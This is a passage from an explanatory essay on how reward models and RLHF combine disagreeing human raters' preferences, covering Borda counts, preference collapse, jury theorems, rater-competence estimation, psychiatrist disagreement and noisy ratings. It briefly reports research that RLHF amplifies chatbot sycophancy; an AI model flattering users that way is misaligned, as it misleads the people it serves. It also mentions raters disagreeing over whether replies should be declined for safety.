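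In one of these surveys, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, on a four-point scale from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The Borda count ranked the third option first, even though it was the second or third preference of Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. Average utility was highest for "not at all likely".

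The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If 20 of the 55 secular raters pretended to like the open reply least, its average would fall to 52.5%, and their favourite would win with 55%. If all 55 did this, the religious reply, which they actually like least, would win.

Real reward models can't set each response's reward independently, because the same parameters determine all the rewards. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, as a result, a simple reward model can rank response A below response B even when every rater prefers A. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

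### Why anonymous choices don't reveal the average

Shirali and colleagues prove that a reward model cannot, in general, learn average utility from data that don't record who made which choice, however many choices the data contain. Without those records, training the model to learn average utility instead is therefore not a general way to avoid these problems.

In the first example, 80% of raters mildly preferred the secular reply, 20% strongly preferred the religious one, and the secular reply won 50.7% of the time. If everyone in a second population preferred the secular reply by 0.03, it would also win 50.7% of the time, so a dataset of anonymous choices would look the same. But the secular reply's average utility is 0.03 higher than the religious reply's in the second population and 0.2 lower in the first, so no method can tell from these choices alone which reply has the higher average.

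Knowing which choices came from the same person helps distinguish the two populations. If every rater judged the pair twice, independently each time, about 31% of raters in the first population would pick the secular reply both times, compared with 26% in the second. The first figure is higher because people in that population differ from one another. Shirali and colleagues use linked choices like these to estimate how much preferences vary, then correct the training for it. The correction is approximate but needs very little information about the raters.

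With more information, the average can be recovered exactly. Suppose there are equal numbers of secular and religious users, and one person of each type judges every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that it is enough to keep only the cases in which all types agree. Both people pick the secular reply with probability σ(0.5)·σ(−3) and the religious one with probability σ(−0.5)·σ(3). Dividing the first by the second gives e^(0.5 − 3), or e^(−2.5). The exponent is the sum of the two utility gaps, so half of it, −1.25, is their average.

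The method wastes data, because the two people in this example disagree 61% of the time and it uses none of those cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, any method in a broad class that trains the chatbot directly on such data must discard the disagreements to find the right answer. Developers can avoid this waste by learning a separate reward for each type and averaging the rewards.

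They want the average partly for a mathematical reason. Adding ten to all of one person's utilities would not change her choices, but it could change the result of a rule that prioritizes whoever has the lowest utility, because she might no longer be that person. It would not change how an average, weighted or not, ranks the replies. But they accept that how to combine people's preferences is a social and political question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

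The ordinary method can still come close to the average, although the impossibility proof rules out a guarantee. Shirali and colleagues trained reward models on simulated choices by three types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. A model trained on anonymous choices agreed with the average in 89.6% of test cases, compared with 93.9% for a model trained only on choices on which all three types agreed.

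### From a narrow lead to near-certain selection

In the first example, the secular reply won by only 50.7% to 49.3%, but a chatbot trained on these choices may not give each reply about half the time, because developers usually train it to earn a high reward, not to match the raters' proportions. To stop the chatbot from changing too much, they add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the chatbot before this stage of training. A number β sets the strength of the penalty.

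Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out the result for two replies. If training succeeds completely, the probability that the chatbot gives reply y is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

where π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives it, p is the share of choices it won, and ∝ means "proportional to". Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the shares to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. An 80% share of the choices becomes a probability of 99.9999% at β = 0.1, if the reference model gives both replies equally often.

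On the same assumption, the secular reply's share of answers rises from 50.7% to about 57% at β = 0.1 and about 95% at β = 0.01. Recruiting equal numbers of secular and religious raters would cut its share at β = 0.1 from about 57% to about 0.1%.

Developers can also leave the chatbot as it is, generate several replies to each prompt and use the one with the highest reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses both techniques and finds that each shifts a chatbot towards high-reward replies, more so as the optimization gets stronger. The paper is mainly about flattery, but the same reasoning applies here. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to produce the secular and the religious reply, and the secular one has a higher reward. If the system picks the best of ten attempts, the user gets the secular reply unless all ten are religious, so the chance of getting it is 99.9%, however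 small the difference in reward.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this "preference collapse", in which the chatbot almost entirely disregards minority preferences. They point out that with no penalty, a reply that 51% of raters prefer would become the only one the chatbot gives. But they trace the problem under ordinary training to the reference model. Even with a perfect reward model and β = 1, the chatbot matches the raters' proportions only if the reference model gave both replies equally often. In experiments with two small language models, the reference model usually gave nearly all of the probability to one of two randomly generated responses, perhaps partly because the responses differed in length and longer texts are less probable. A chatbot may therefore neglect a reply that the reference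 model rarely produced, even if raters liked it.

These formulas describe the result of perfect training, and real training may stop well short of it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also cautions that the result isn't always more concentrated than human responses. That depends on the reward, the reference model and the human responses used for comparison.

Amplifying the majority's preference can sometimes be good. If 80% of raters pick the right answer to a multiplication problem and 20% make a mistake, everyone is better off with a chatbot that always gives the right answer. Slocum and colleagues trained chatbots on a dataset in which raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and they cite research attributing much of this to random error. Their training method can in theory reproduce the raters' proportions exactly, but it worked best when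 it still exaggerated the majority's preferences somewhat. They suggest that the exaggeration removes some of the noise. It does harm when raters in the minority want something different rather than making a mistake.

### The second premise, restated

A more accurate second premise would be that the population reward reflects how often the recruited raters chose each response over the alternatives they saw. The argument still holds with this premise, because it only requires that the reward measure something other than quality. But the change affects who can lose out, because a large group with mild preferences can lose to a smaller group with strong ones, and a majority can lose to a compromise that few people like best.

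The population reward serves everyone well when people agree about which reply is better and differ only in how much they care. It can also rank replies correctly by average utility when people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for cases where individual differences behave like random noise, independent from one reply to the next and with the same distribution for each. Differences over the wording of a recipe may be roughly like that. The grieving users are different because a large group leans slightly one way and a small group leans strongly the other.

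If both groups cared equally, the reply with more supporters would also have the higher average utility, so the reward would rank the two replies correctly by that standard. The 20% who want religious consolation would still get the secular reply almost every time unless the system learned something about them.

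## When agreement is evidence of quality, and when experts dissent

Most raters choosing a reply may be good evidence that it is better, though their choice doesn't make it better. If 80 out of 100 people say that 17 × 24 is 408, someone who got 398 should check her work. It is much less obvious that 20 people have anything to check when the other 80 prefer the secular consolation. The mathematics of voting helps explain the difference, because it specifies when a majority is more reliable than its members.

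### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet proved the first result of this kind in 1785. It holds under three conditions, which *Jury Theorems* (2021), an encyclopedia article, discusses in detail:

- **One true answer.** One of two options is correct, and which one it is doesn't depend on the vote.
- **Competence.** Every judge has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.
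- **Independence.** Learning that one judge is right doesn't change the probability that another is.

A majority then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1. (The theorem considers groups with an odd number of members, to avoid ties.)

Take five judges who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

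So the group is right about 84% of the time, although no member is right more than 70% of the time. Adding judges helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives about 32% for the group, and about 2% for a group of 101.

Secret voting doesn't guarantee independence, because judges who never confer can still make the same mistake for the same reason. Shared evidence, shared concepts and even a hot or noisy room can affect all of them. Suppose nine questions in ten are straightforward, and each judge gets those right 75% of the time. The tenth is misleading, and each judge gets it right only 25% of the time. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall, and a majority vote of five judges is right 82% of the time. Adding more judges can't raise that above 90%, because a large group gets nearly every misleading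 question wrong.

People who rate chatbot replies follow the same instructions and read the same two replies, so they can make the same mistakes. A confident explanation of a wrong calculation can mislead every rater who doesn't check it, and hiring more raters who don't check won't correct the error.

The condition that there be one correct answer is harder to meet for consolation or poetry. *Jury Theorems* allows that judgements of taste may express desires, which can't be correct or incorrect, and in that case the theorem doesn't apply. The article suggests that in politics the real problem is often that the question is badly defined. Voters in a presidential election may be deciding who would best promote the public good, or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Similarly, when raters are asked to pick the "better" reply, one may pick what most users would like and another what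 she would like herself, so their combined votes don't clearly answer either question.

Even if beauty is a matter of fact, a vote may give the wrong answer. The article describes a result by Morreau (2021) about judges who grade a work as, for example, "beautiful", "neutral" or "ugly", with the median grade as the group's verdict. Adding judges is sure to help only if they are not much more likely to err in one direction than in the other. But nobody can overrate a masterpiece that deserves the top grade, so every mistake is an underestimate, and the median is too low unless more than half the judges recognize how good the work is.

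### Estimating competence from agreement

Condorcet's theorem assumes that the judges are competent, but developers usually don't know how competent their raters are. A common remedy comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true answer. Data-labelling companies now use the same method for crowd workers, and Toloka's *DawidSkene* documentation describes its two alternating calculations. In outline, the procedure is:

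1. Start with a guess at the correct answers, such as the majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's answers with the guess, and estimate how often she makes each kind of error.
3. Recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to raters who make fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

This helps when some raters are careless, because it reduces their influence without anyone checking answers by hand. But step 2 measures competence by agreement with other raters, so a rater who applies a different standard also appears to make errors.

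Suppose ten raters compare 100 pairs of replies. In 60 ordinary pairs, one reply contains a factual or spelling mistake, and all ten raters prefer the reply without it. In the other 40, one reply offers secular consolation and the other religious consolation. Eight raters prefer the secular replies and two prefer the religious ones. Everyone follows her own standard 90% of the time and slips 10% of the time. The eight decide nearly every vote, so the estimated answers nearly always match their standard. To keep the arithmetic short, let the model estimate a single accuracy for each rater:

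| | Each of the eight | Each of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the estimated answers, ordinary pairs | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement with the estimated answers, consolation pairs | 90% | 10% |
| Estimated accuracy over all 100 pairs | 90% | 58% |
| Weight of one vote | 2.20 | 0.32 |

The weight of a vote is log(a/(1 − a)), where a is the rater's estimated accuracy. A religious rater's estimated accuracy is lower, so her vote counts for about a seventh of a secular rater's, even on spelling, where she is just as good. On a consolation pair where everyone follows her own standard, the raters split eight to two. After weighting, the model puts the odds in favour of the secular reply at more than 20 million to one. It therefore treats the smaller group as almost certainly wrong, when the two groups have different standards.

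The result is worse if 80 of the 100 pairs are about consolation. Each religious rater then agrees with the estimated answers only 26% of the time, and her vote gets a negative weight, so the model treats her choice of a reply as evidence against that reply. This happens on the ordinary pairs too. When she correctly picks the reply without a spelling mistake, her vote lowers the model's confidence in it. If the company had recruited eight religious raters and two secular ones, the same procedure would have classed the secular raters as incompetent.

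The two religious raters agree with each other 82% of the time, which suggests that they are not just careless. A rater who read 16 of the 100 pairs carefully and guessed the rest would also score 58%, but two such raters would agree with each other only about 51% of the time. The standard model can't use this evidence because it assumes that each pair has one correct answer and that raters err independently. Some later models estimate a separate truth for each group.

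### Whether a group shares an answer key

Anthropologists have a similar problem when they question people about a culture without knowing the right answers. Romney, Weller and Batchelder developed cultural consensus theory to solve it in *Culture as Consensus* (1986). The University of Manchester's *What is Cultural Consensus Analysis?* compares the method to recovering a test's lost answer key from the answers of people who know the subject.

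A person with competence D knows the answers to a proportion D of the questions and guesses the rest. On a true-or-false question, two people certainly match if both know the answer, and they match half the time if at least one of them is guessing. Their probability of matching is therefore

M = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2

which rearranges to D₁D₂ = 2M − 1. One pair of people can't reveal two competences, but three people can reveal three. Suppose Ana matches Ben on 86% of questions and Carla on 81.5%, while Ben matches Carla on 78%. The three products are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Multiplying Ana's two products and dividing by the third gives her competence squared, 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. Ben's is 0.8 and Carla's is 0.7.

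Romney and colleagues tested whether agreement alone could reveal competence, using 41 students who answered 40 general knowledge questions. The competences they inferred from agreement correlated at 0.93 with those they calculated from the students' actual scores. The method also recovered the correct answer to every question but one, for which most students wrongly believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. Just four students, two of whom knew little, were enough to recover 37 of the 40 answers. So agreement can be very good evidence when people are answering a question of fact and at least some of them know the answer.

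Unlike Dawid and Skene's procedure, cultural consensus theory includes a test of whether people share an answer key. Researchers use factor analysis, which finds how few underlying quantities could account for a table of agreements. If everyone uses the same key, one factor, competence, should account for most of the pattern, and everyone should have a positive value on it. Romney and colleagues look for a main factor several times as large as the next.

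Romney and colleagues applied the test to answers from people in a Guatemalan town, who had classified 27 diseases in two ways. When 24 people said which diseases were contagious, the main factor accounted for 69% of the variation and the next for 8%, so they appeared to share an answer key. When 23 people said which diseases needed "hot" or "cold" remedies, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values on the first, so the group did not appear to share a key. The researchers checked whether the other 12 shared a key of their own and found that they did not. A majority vote would have produced an answer for nearly every disease without showing whether people shared a key.

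Shared answers can pass the test and still be false. Of the 24 people who agreed so well about contagion, 17 classified polio as not contagious, although it spreads from person to person. The method recovers what members of a culture believe, which is usually what an anthropologist wants to know. Calling the result quality requires a further reason to think the beliefs are correct.

The test can also overlook a small minority. In the example with 60 ordinary pairs and 40 consolation pairs, everyone has a positive value on the main factor, which is more than four times as large as the next, compared with about five times for the students. A researcher could easily conclude that all ten raters share a key, unless she noticed that the second factor was much larger than the third. With 80 consolation pairs, the religious raters' values turn negative and the data fail the test, as they should.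 Romney and colleagues designed the method for shared beliefs, "not idiosyncratic preferences", and say that preference data need other models.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

People with the same professional training seem more likely than members of the public to share a standard. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three certified psychiatrists. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with symptoms such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or compulsions, and collected 360 replies from four language models. After spending 90 minutes learning the rating scales and practising together, the psychiatrists separately scored every reply on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and potential harm, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist.

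The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation (ICC). *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes it as the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or random error. Under a common guideline, values below 0.40 are poor. The psychiatrists' ICC ranged from 0.295 for active listening to 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of what an AI can do). Across all factors it was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation reflected differences between the replies.

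On boundaries, the psychiatrists disagreed more than chance would predict by another measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which was −0.203. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2 out of 5. Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that Expert A gave a 4.

The versions of these measures that Jafari and colleagues use also count it as disagreement when one rater is stricter than another, so this result doesn't mean that the two ranked the replies in opposite orders. Two teachers who rank every essay identically would still disagree by these measures if one always gave a lower grade. If the psychiatrists had compared pairs of replies, as raters usually do for a reward model, differences in strictness would not have affected the results. But Expert C gave nearly every reply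 the same score for boundaries, so there is hardly any ranking to compare on that factor. The low figures therefore show that the psychiatrists didn't apply a common scale, but they are weaker evidence about how often the three would have picked different replies from a pair.

The interviews suggest why the scales differed. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly satisfied if it couldn't. Expert B worried about replies that were safe but so cold that the user would close the chat and not try again. Expert C thought that a reply suitable for one community could be wrong for another, and that a chatbot can't know who is reading, so C gave a high score for boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. On boundaries, Expert A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

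Experts A and C could agree on what a reply says and still score it differently. Either could be factually wrong about whether it includes the reminder, but whether it needs one depends on what the chatbot is for and who uses it, so the goal test applies to that question. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists' disagreement is one of principle, and that averaging their scores produces a standard none of them holds.

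I would put somewhat less weight on the interviews than the paper does. People can give a coherent explanation for ratings they made partly by habit, and nobody rated the same reply twice, so the study can't show how consistent each psychiatrist was. The paper also describes the harm scales in two incompatible ways. In the method, 5 is the best score on every factor, but in the results, a high harm score means more harm. Expert C gave the highest harm scores, so C saw either the most danger in the replies or the least, depending on which description is right.

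Jafari and colleagues emphasize in their abstract that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. In their detailed results, however, disagreement was slightly greater for replies that might reinforce hallucinations (an average deviation of 0.602 points) than for replies about suicide (0.598). It was lowest for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (0.461). These differences are small on a five-point scale, though the researchers found that the gap between suicide and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder was unlikely to be due to chance.

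### More experts, or more discussion

One response to disagreement is to recruit more people. If further psychiatrists resembled these three, then by a standard formula, averaging the scores of about nine of them would give an ICC of 0.75, which is excellent under the guideline. Reaching the same level for boundaries would take about 32. That average would be stable, since another group of 32 from the same population would produce nearly the same scores. But Jafari and colleagues say that larger pools can't resolve the disagreement, and they are right in the sense that the average would still combine different standards, and would change if the profession had more members like Expert C.

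A larger panel would help with questions that have a true answer, but perhaps not by much. Expert A said that psychiatrists are only 54% accurate at predicting suicide risk. If each psychiatrist has a 54% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, a majority of three independent psychiatrists would be right 56% of the time.

Discussion could improve accuracy more, although it makes judges less independent. *Jury Theorems* illustrates this with judges who are right 40% of the time before a discussion and 80% of the time after it. If their errors were still independent, the chance that a majority of five is right would rise from 32% to 94%. In practice, they would share some errors as well as information, and a persuasive member can convince everyone of a wrong answer.

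Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion would have helped. They argue that Expert A or Expert C would have had to give up a defensible view, and that agreement reached through longer training might have reflected conformity. That is plausible for disagreements about boundaries. But the psychiatrists didn't discuss their disagreements after rating the replies, so the study doesn't establish that the disagreements would have persisted if they had. Expert C might have learned that frequent reminders drive some patients away, or Expert A might have learned that some users mistake a chatbot for a therapist. Such facts could change what either expert thinks a reply should include, without anyone giving in to the group.

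### What experts can show other people

Experts can also disagree with the public. Suppose professional translators and crowd workers compare two English translations of a Finnish contract. The crowd workers, who can't read Finnish, prefer the more fluent version. The translators prefer the other one because the fluent version leaves out a "not", which reverses one party's obligation, and they can prove this by pointing to the original. The crowd workers' votes are evidence of fluency but not of accuracy, however many of them agree.

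When a question has a correct answer, a few good judges can outperform a larger group. If people's errors are independent, one expert who is right 90% of the time does better than a majority vote of five people who are each right 70% of the time. It would take nine such people to match her. Adding weaker judges to a strong panel can make it less reliable.

It is harder to say what experts know about a poem. Imagine that ten poets and ten other readers compare two birthday poems by a chatbot. Most of the other readers prefer the one with neat rhymes, but the poets find those rhymes stale because they have seen them in hundreds of poems. The poets could show how common the rhymes are by counting them in other poems, and Hume would treat their wide reading as a reason to trust their judgment. The poem's lack of originality may not matter if a reader wants it for her aunt's birthday card, but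 she should listen to the poets if she wants to submit it to a magazine.

Bourdieu would suspect that the poets agree because they had the same teachers. One test is whether their verdicts predict anything besides other poets' verdicts, such as which poems people still want to reread a month later. Another is whether readers who have heard the poets explain a fault then notice it in poems the poets haven't discussed. Neither test would settle whether the fault matters, but either could show that the poets are responding to something in the poems.

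### TasteBench and the expert majority

Developers also use expert votes to test whether AI systems have good judgement. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) present TasteBench, a pilot benchmark from the company Chance AI, in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*. They use "taste" to mean the ability to tell good work from bad, which is closer to Hume's sense of the word than to mere liking. Three experts compared 250 pairs of items, including posters, logos, book covers and technical designs. They judged which item was better made, more coherent or more appropriate to its purpose, and were told to ignore popularity. The majority's choice became the correct answer, and a model's score is the share of pairs on which it agrees with the majority.

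Unlike the psychiatrists, the experts were unanimous on 247 of the 250 pairs, but this is weaker evidence of a shared standard than it seems because the pairs were easy. The benchmark's builders had an intended answer for most of them, and the experts' choice matched it on all 225 pairs that the researchers checked. All five AI models in the pilot scored 100% on the brand, book and technology pairs, and between 84% and 91% on the visual ones. Wu and colleagues treat the perfect scores as a sign that the pairs were too easy to measure anything, rather than as proof of good taste.

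They also found two flaws in how they had built the pairs. The preferred item came first 95.6% of the time, so a program could reach that score by always picking the first item. A program that looked for telltale words in the file names would score 91.2%. The researchers shuffled the order before testing the models, so the first flaw doesn't explain the models' scores. But if the experts saw the original order, a habit of favouring the first item could have increased their agreement.

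The pilot therefore shows that three people can agree about clear differences in craft, but not that they would agree about two good posters in different styles, where a standard of taste would be most controversial. On such pairs, a majority of three is weak evidence even if there is a correct answer. If each expert is independently right 70% of the time, a unanimous verdict is right about 93% of the time, but a two-to-one majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single expert.

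To leave out contested pairs, TasteBench keeps only those on which at least 60% of the experts agree. With three experts and two options, at least two always agree, so the rule can't exclude anything. With seven experts, it would exclude every pair on which they split four to three. The remaining pairs would give a more stable score, but the benchmark would test models only where experts mostly agree. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may discard "theoretically interesting contested taste", and that a panel's judgement reflects who is on it. A high score would show that a model agrees with this kind of expert on fairly clear cases, but not that its choice is right when experts differ.

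### Who certifies the experts

Someone has to choose the panel. Wu and colleagues identify their experts by number and confirm that they are human, but don't describe their training. The psychiatrists had recognized qualifications, which are evidence that they can diagnose and treat patients but don't settle whether a chatbot should keep reminding people that it isn't a professional.

A track record is better evidence when someone can check the results. An agency could test translators on documents with known errors and hire those who find the most. Consolation is harder to check, because its effects may take months to appear and the rater never meets the user. Agreement with other experts is easier to measure, but it can't by itself show that a panel judges well. The two religious raters failed the agreement test because they were outnumbered, and they would have passed in a group that shared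 their views.

*Jury Theorems* describes a related dispute about whether competent people should have more political power. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people are more competent than others but rejects government by experts, because nobody can identify the most competent beyond reasonable doubt. The people left out could reasonably object to being ruled by those chosen. A panel that rates chatbots has much less power than a government, so it seems fair to demand less proof of its members' competence. But a religious user can make a similar objection if developers treat her preference as an error only because a panel chosen for some other skill disagreed.

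Experts who disagree can still have useful knowledge. Jafari and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far raters agreed, ask experts to state their approach before they start, and keep the ratings labelled by approach. They also suggest sending the most disputed cases to a person for review. For boundaries, developers could ask the psychiatrists whether a reply states that it comes from an AI, and then decide separately whether it should. Psychiatrists, patients and the people who care for them all have relevant knowledge for that decision. A crisis line can choose a standard that suits its users, but developers of a general-purpose chatbot may not be able to tell whether the next person is in danger or just curious, so any fixed standard will probably be wrong for some users.

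## Telling stable preferences from noise

The argument's third premise is that some deviations are legitimate. A deviation is legitimate only if it expresses something a person wants, and some are just careless clicks. Suppose 100 people compare two replies, and 20 of them click at random. Of the other 80, 72 prefer reply A and 8 prefer reply B. If the random clicks split evenly, A wins 82 to 18. Ten of the 18 votes for B are then noise, compared with ten of the 82 votes for A.

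A vote for the less popular reply is therefore much more likely to be noise, although the eight people who prefer B were as careful as the 72 who prefer A. A developer would be right to conclude little from any one vote for B. But if she dismissed all 18, she would also discard eight real preferences, which she can't identify from the votes alone.

### Four kinds of response

Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, many of their answers seemed close to random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on this research to argue that developers should check whether raters' responses are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response:

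| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example from PRISM | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same friendly reply to "Hello" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | She forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for the same noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Ask in a better way, and interpret the answer with caution |
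| Measurement artifact | She misunderstands the task or doesn't read the reply | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Stable preference | She has a real view, though it may not be fully settled | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement | Train on it, and allow for differences between people |

Ghafouri and colleagues call the last kind a "genuine preference". They expect it to recur at a different time, survive a change of wording, fit the person's other views and predict their behavior. Personalization can't help with non-attitudes, because a user profile fitted to them would only describe noise.

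The examples come from a search of PRISM for people who had scored nearly identical material twice. Of 683 such pairs of scores, 136 differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In about half of the 136, the responses were different, so the change in score may have been justified. The researchers kept the 44 pairs in which the prompt, response and model were the same. They read these pairs and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a real but unsettled preference.

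The researchers classified only ratings that had changed, so 57% is not the share of non-attitudes among all ratings. If someone gave the greeting 80 points every time, those ratings would not be among the 44. The classification also depends on what the researchers could imagine someone caring about. They counted all 18 changes on greetings, thanks and similar content as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference behind them. But a person might enjoy a cheerful greeting the first time and find it tiresome the third.

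### A filter for inconsistent raters

The study's second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, but the researchers identified three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's scores for the two versions were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

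Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent raters affect a group's verdict:

1. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and looked at raters who had scored at least five prompts on a theme.
2. They measured how much a rater's scores varied within the theme, and divided this by how much they varied across random sets of her scores. A higher ratio counted as less consistent.
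3. They split the raters into two groups at the median ratio.
4. They repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took the majority's view of whether each prompt was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line.

According to the paper, filtering out the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts, and the more consistent raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The 18.6% is hard to check because the appendix doesn't show how it follows from the reported counts. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when panels contained only the more consistent raters and on 11 when they contained only the less consistent ones.

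A more serious problem is that the ratio compares scores for different prompts, not repeated scores for the same one. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from harmless to invasive. A careful rater might score them 5, 20, 50, 75 and 95, while someone who distrusts every question about privacy gives them all 80. The careful rater would tend to look less consistent by this ratio, so filtering on it could remove people who distinguish between the prompts and keep people who react to the topic.

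The less consistent raters were also more permissive, so removing them makes the panel stricter whether or not their judgments were noise. A filter meant to remove careless raters could therefore remove a permissive point of view. It probably wouldn't single out a demographic group, since age, politics, religion and similar traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, but people can share that view without belonging to the same demographic group. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering produces better reward models.

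### What raters disagree about

It is easier to take a disagreement seriously when the two replies give people a reason to disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for such reasons in two datasets of requests, mostly from real users. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both replies in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as divided if raters preferred different replies and at least one of them had a strong preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. (The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, and the researchers put them back.)

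They then read samples of divided pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories:

| Cause of disagreement | What raters differ about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which of two reasonable readings of the prompt to follow | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
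| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies declining | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to decline a task as beyond the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to carry out the request at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | How much a mistake in a reply matters, if they notice it | 14% | 24% |

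The shares add up to more than 100% because raters can disagree about a pair for several reasons. Zhang and colleagues find that more than 75% of disagreements involve matters such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt, and conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes by raters. Many of these cases resemble a preference for a concise or copious style, which Hume considered innocent. When the prompt is underspecified, raters may disagree only because they have assumed different goals. A rater who misses a false statement, however, is mistaken.

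The researchers inferred these causes from the replies without asking the raters for their reasons. If a rater clicks carelessly and one reply is much longer than the other, the disagreement still looks like one about verbosity. The labels also depended partly on interpretation. Three of the researchers labelled the same pairs and agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was just under 0.6). So the 75% is the share of disagreements in which the researchers could see a cause of this kind, and the share that expresses a preference may be smaller.

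Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models distinguish pairs of replies that divide raters from pairs on which raters agree. They trained a model on HelpSteer2 to predict raters' merged scores, then applied it to pairs it had not seen. When raters agreed on a winner, the predicted scores for the two replies differed by 1.57 points on average. When most raters called the pair a tie, the gap was 0.86. When raters strongly preferred opposite replies, it was 1.34, closer to the gap for an agreed winner than for a tie. Training a chatbot on such rewards would reinforce taking one side of a dispute almost as strongly as giving a reply that everyone prefers.

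Reward models trained on every rater's choice, instead of a merged label, still didn't identify the pairs of responses that divided raters. The researchers measured how well a small gap between two responses' reward scores identifies divided pairs by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random agreed one. Chance gives an AUROC of 0.5, and Bradley-Terry reward models trained on all choices scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2. An automated judge also failed to distinguish the two kinds of pairs, picking a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's divided pairs and 73.1% of its agreed ones.

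Reward models that predict both the average opinion and how far opinions spread were better than ordinary models at identifying pairs that divide raters, with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.58. They were about as accurate as ordinary models at predicting which reply people would choose. The AUROCs are some evidence that disagreement isn't only carelessness. If raters clicked at random equally often on every pair, the content of the replies would not help to predict which pairs divide them. But an AUROC of 0.62 is far from reliable, and some pairs may divide people because the replies are difficult to judge.

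### Whether preferences last

People can have a sensible reason to disagree about one pair without having the same preference next time. Eldagla and colleagues tested for lasting preferences by setting every user's fitted deviation to zero, which should make predictions of new choices worse if the deviations contain such preferences. For 200 users of Community Alignment, the five-country dataset that the example of the grieving user comes from, accuracy changed by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. In PRISM, a user's own fitted preferences predicted her choices no better than a randomly chosen user's did.

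The per-user deviations still added nothing when the researchers removed the penalty on them, so too much shrinkage didn't cause this result. The deviations also didn't help for the 37 users with at least 250 pairs each. For new users, fitting a deviation to only five pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

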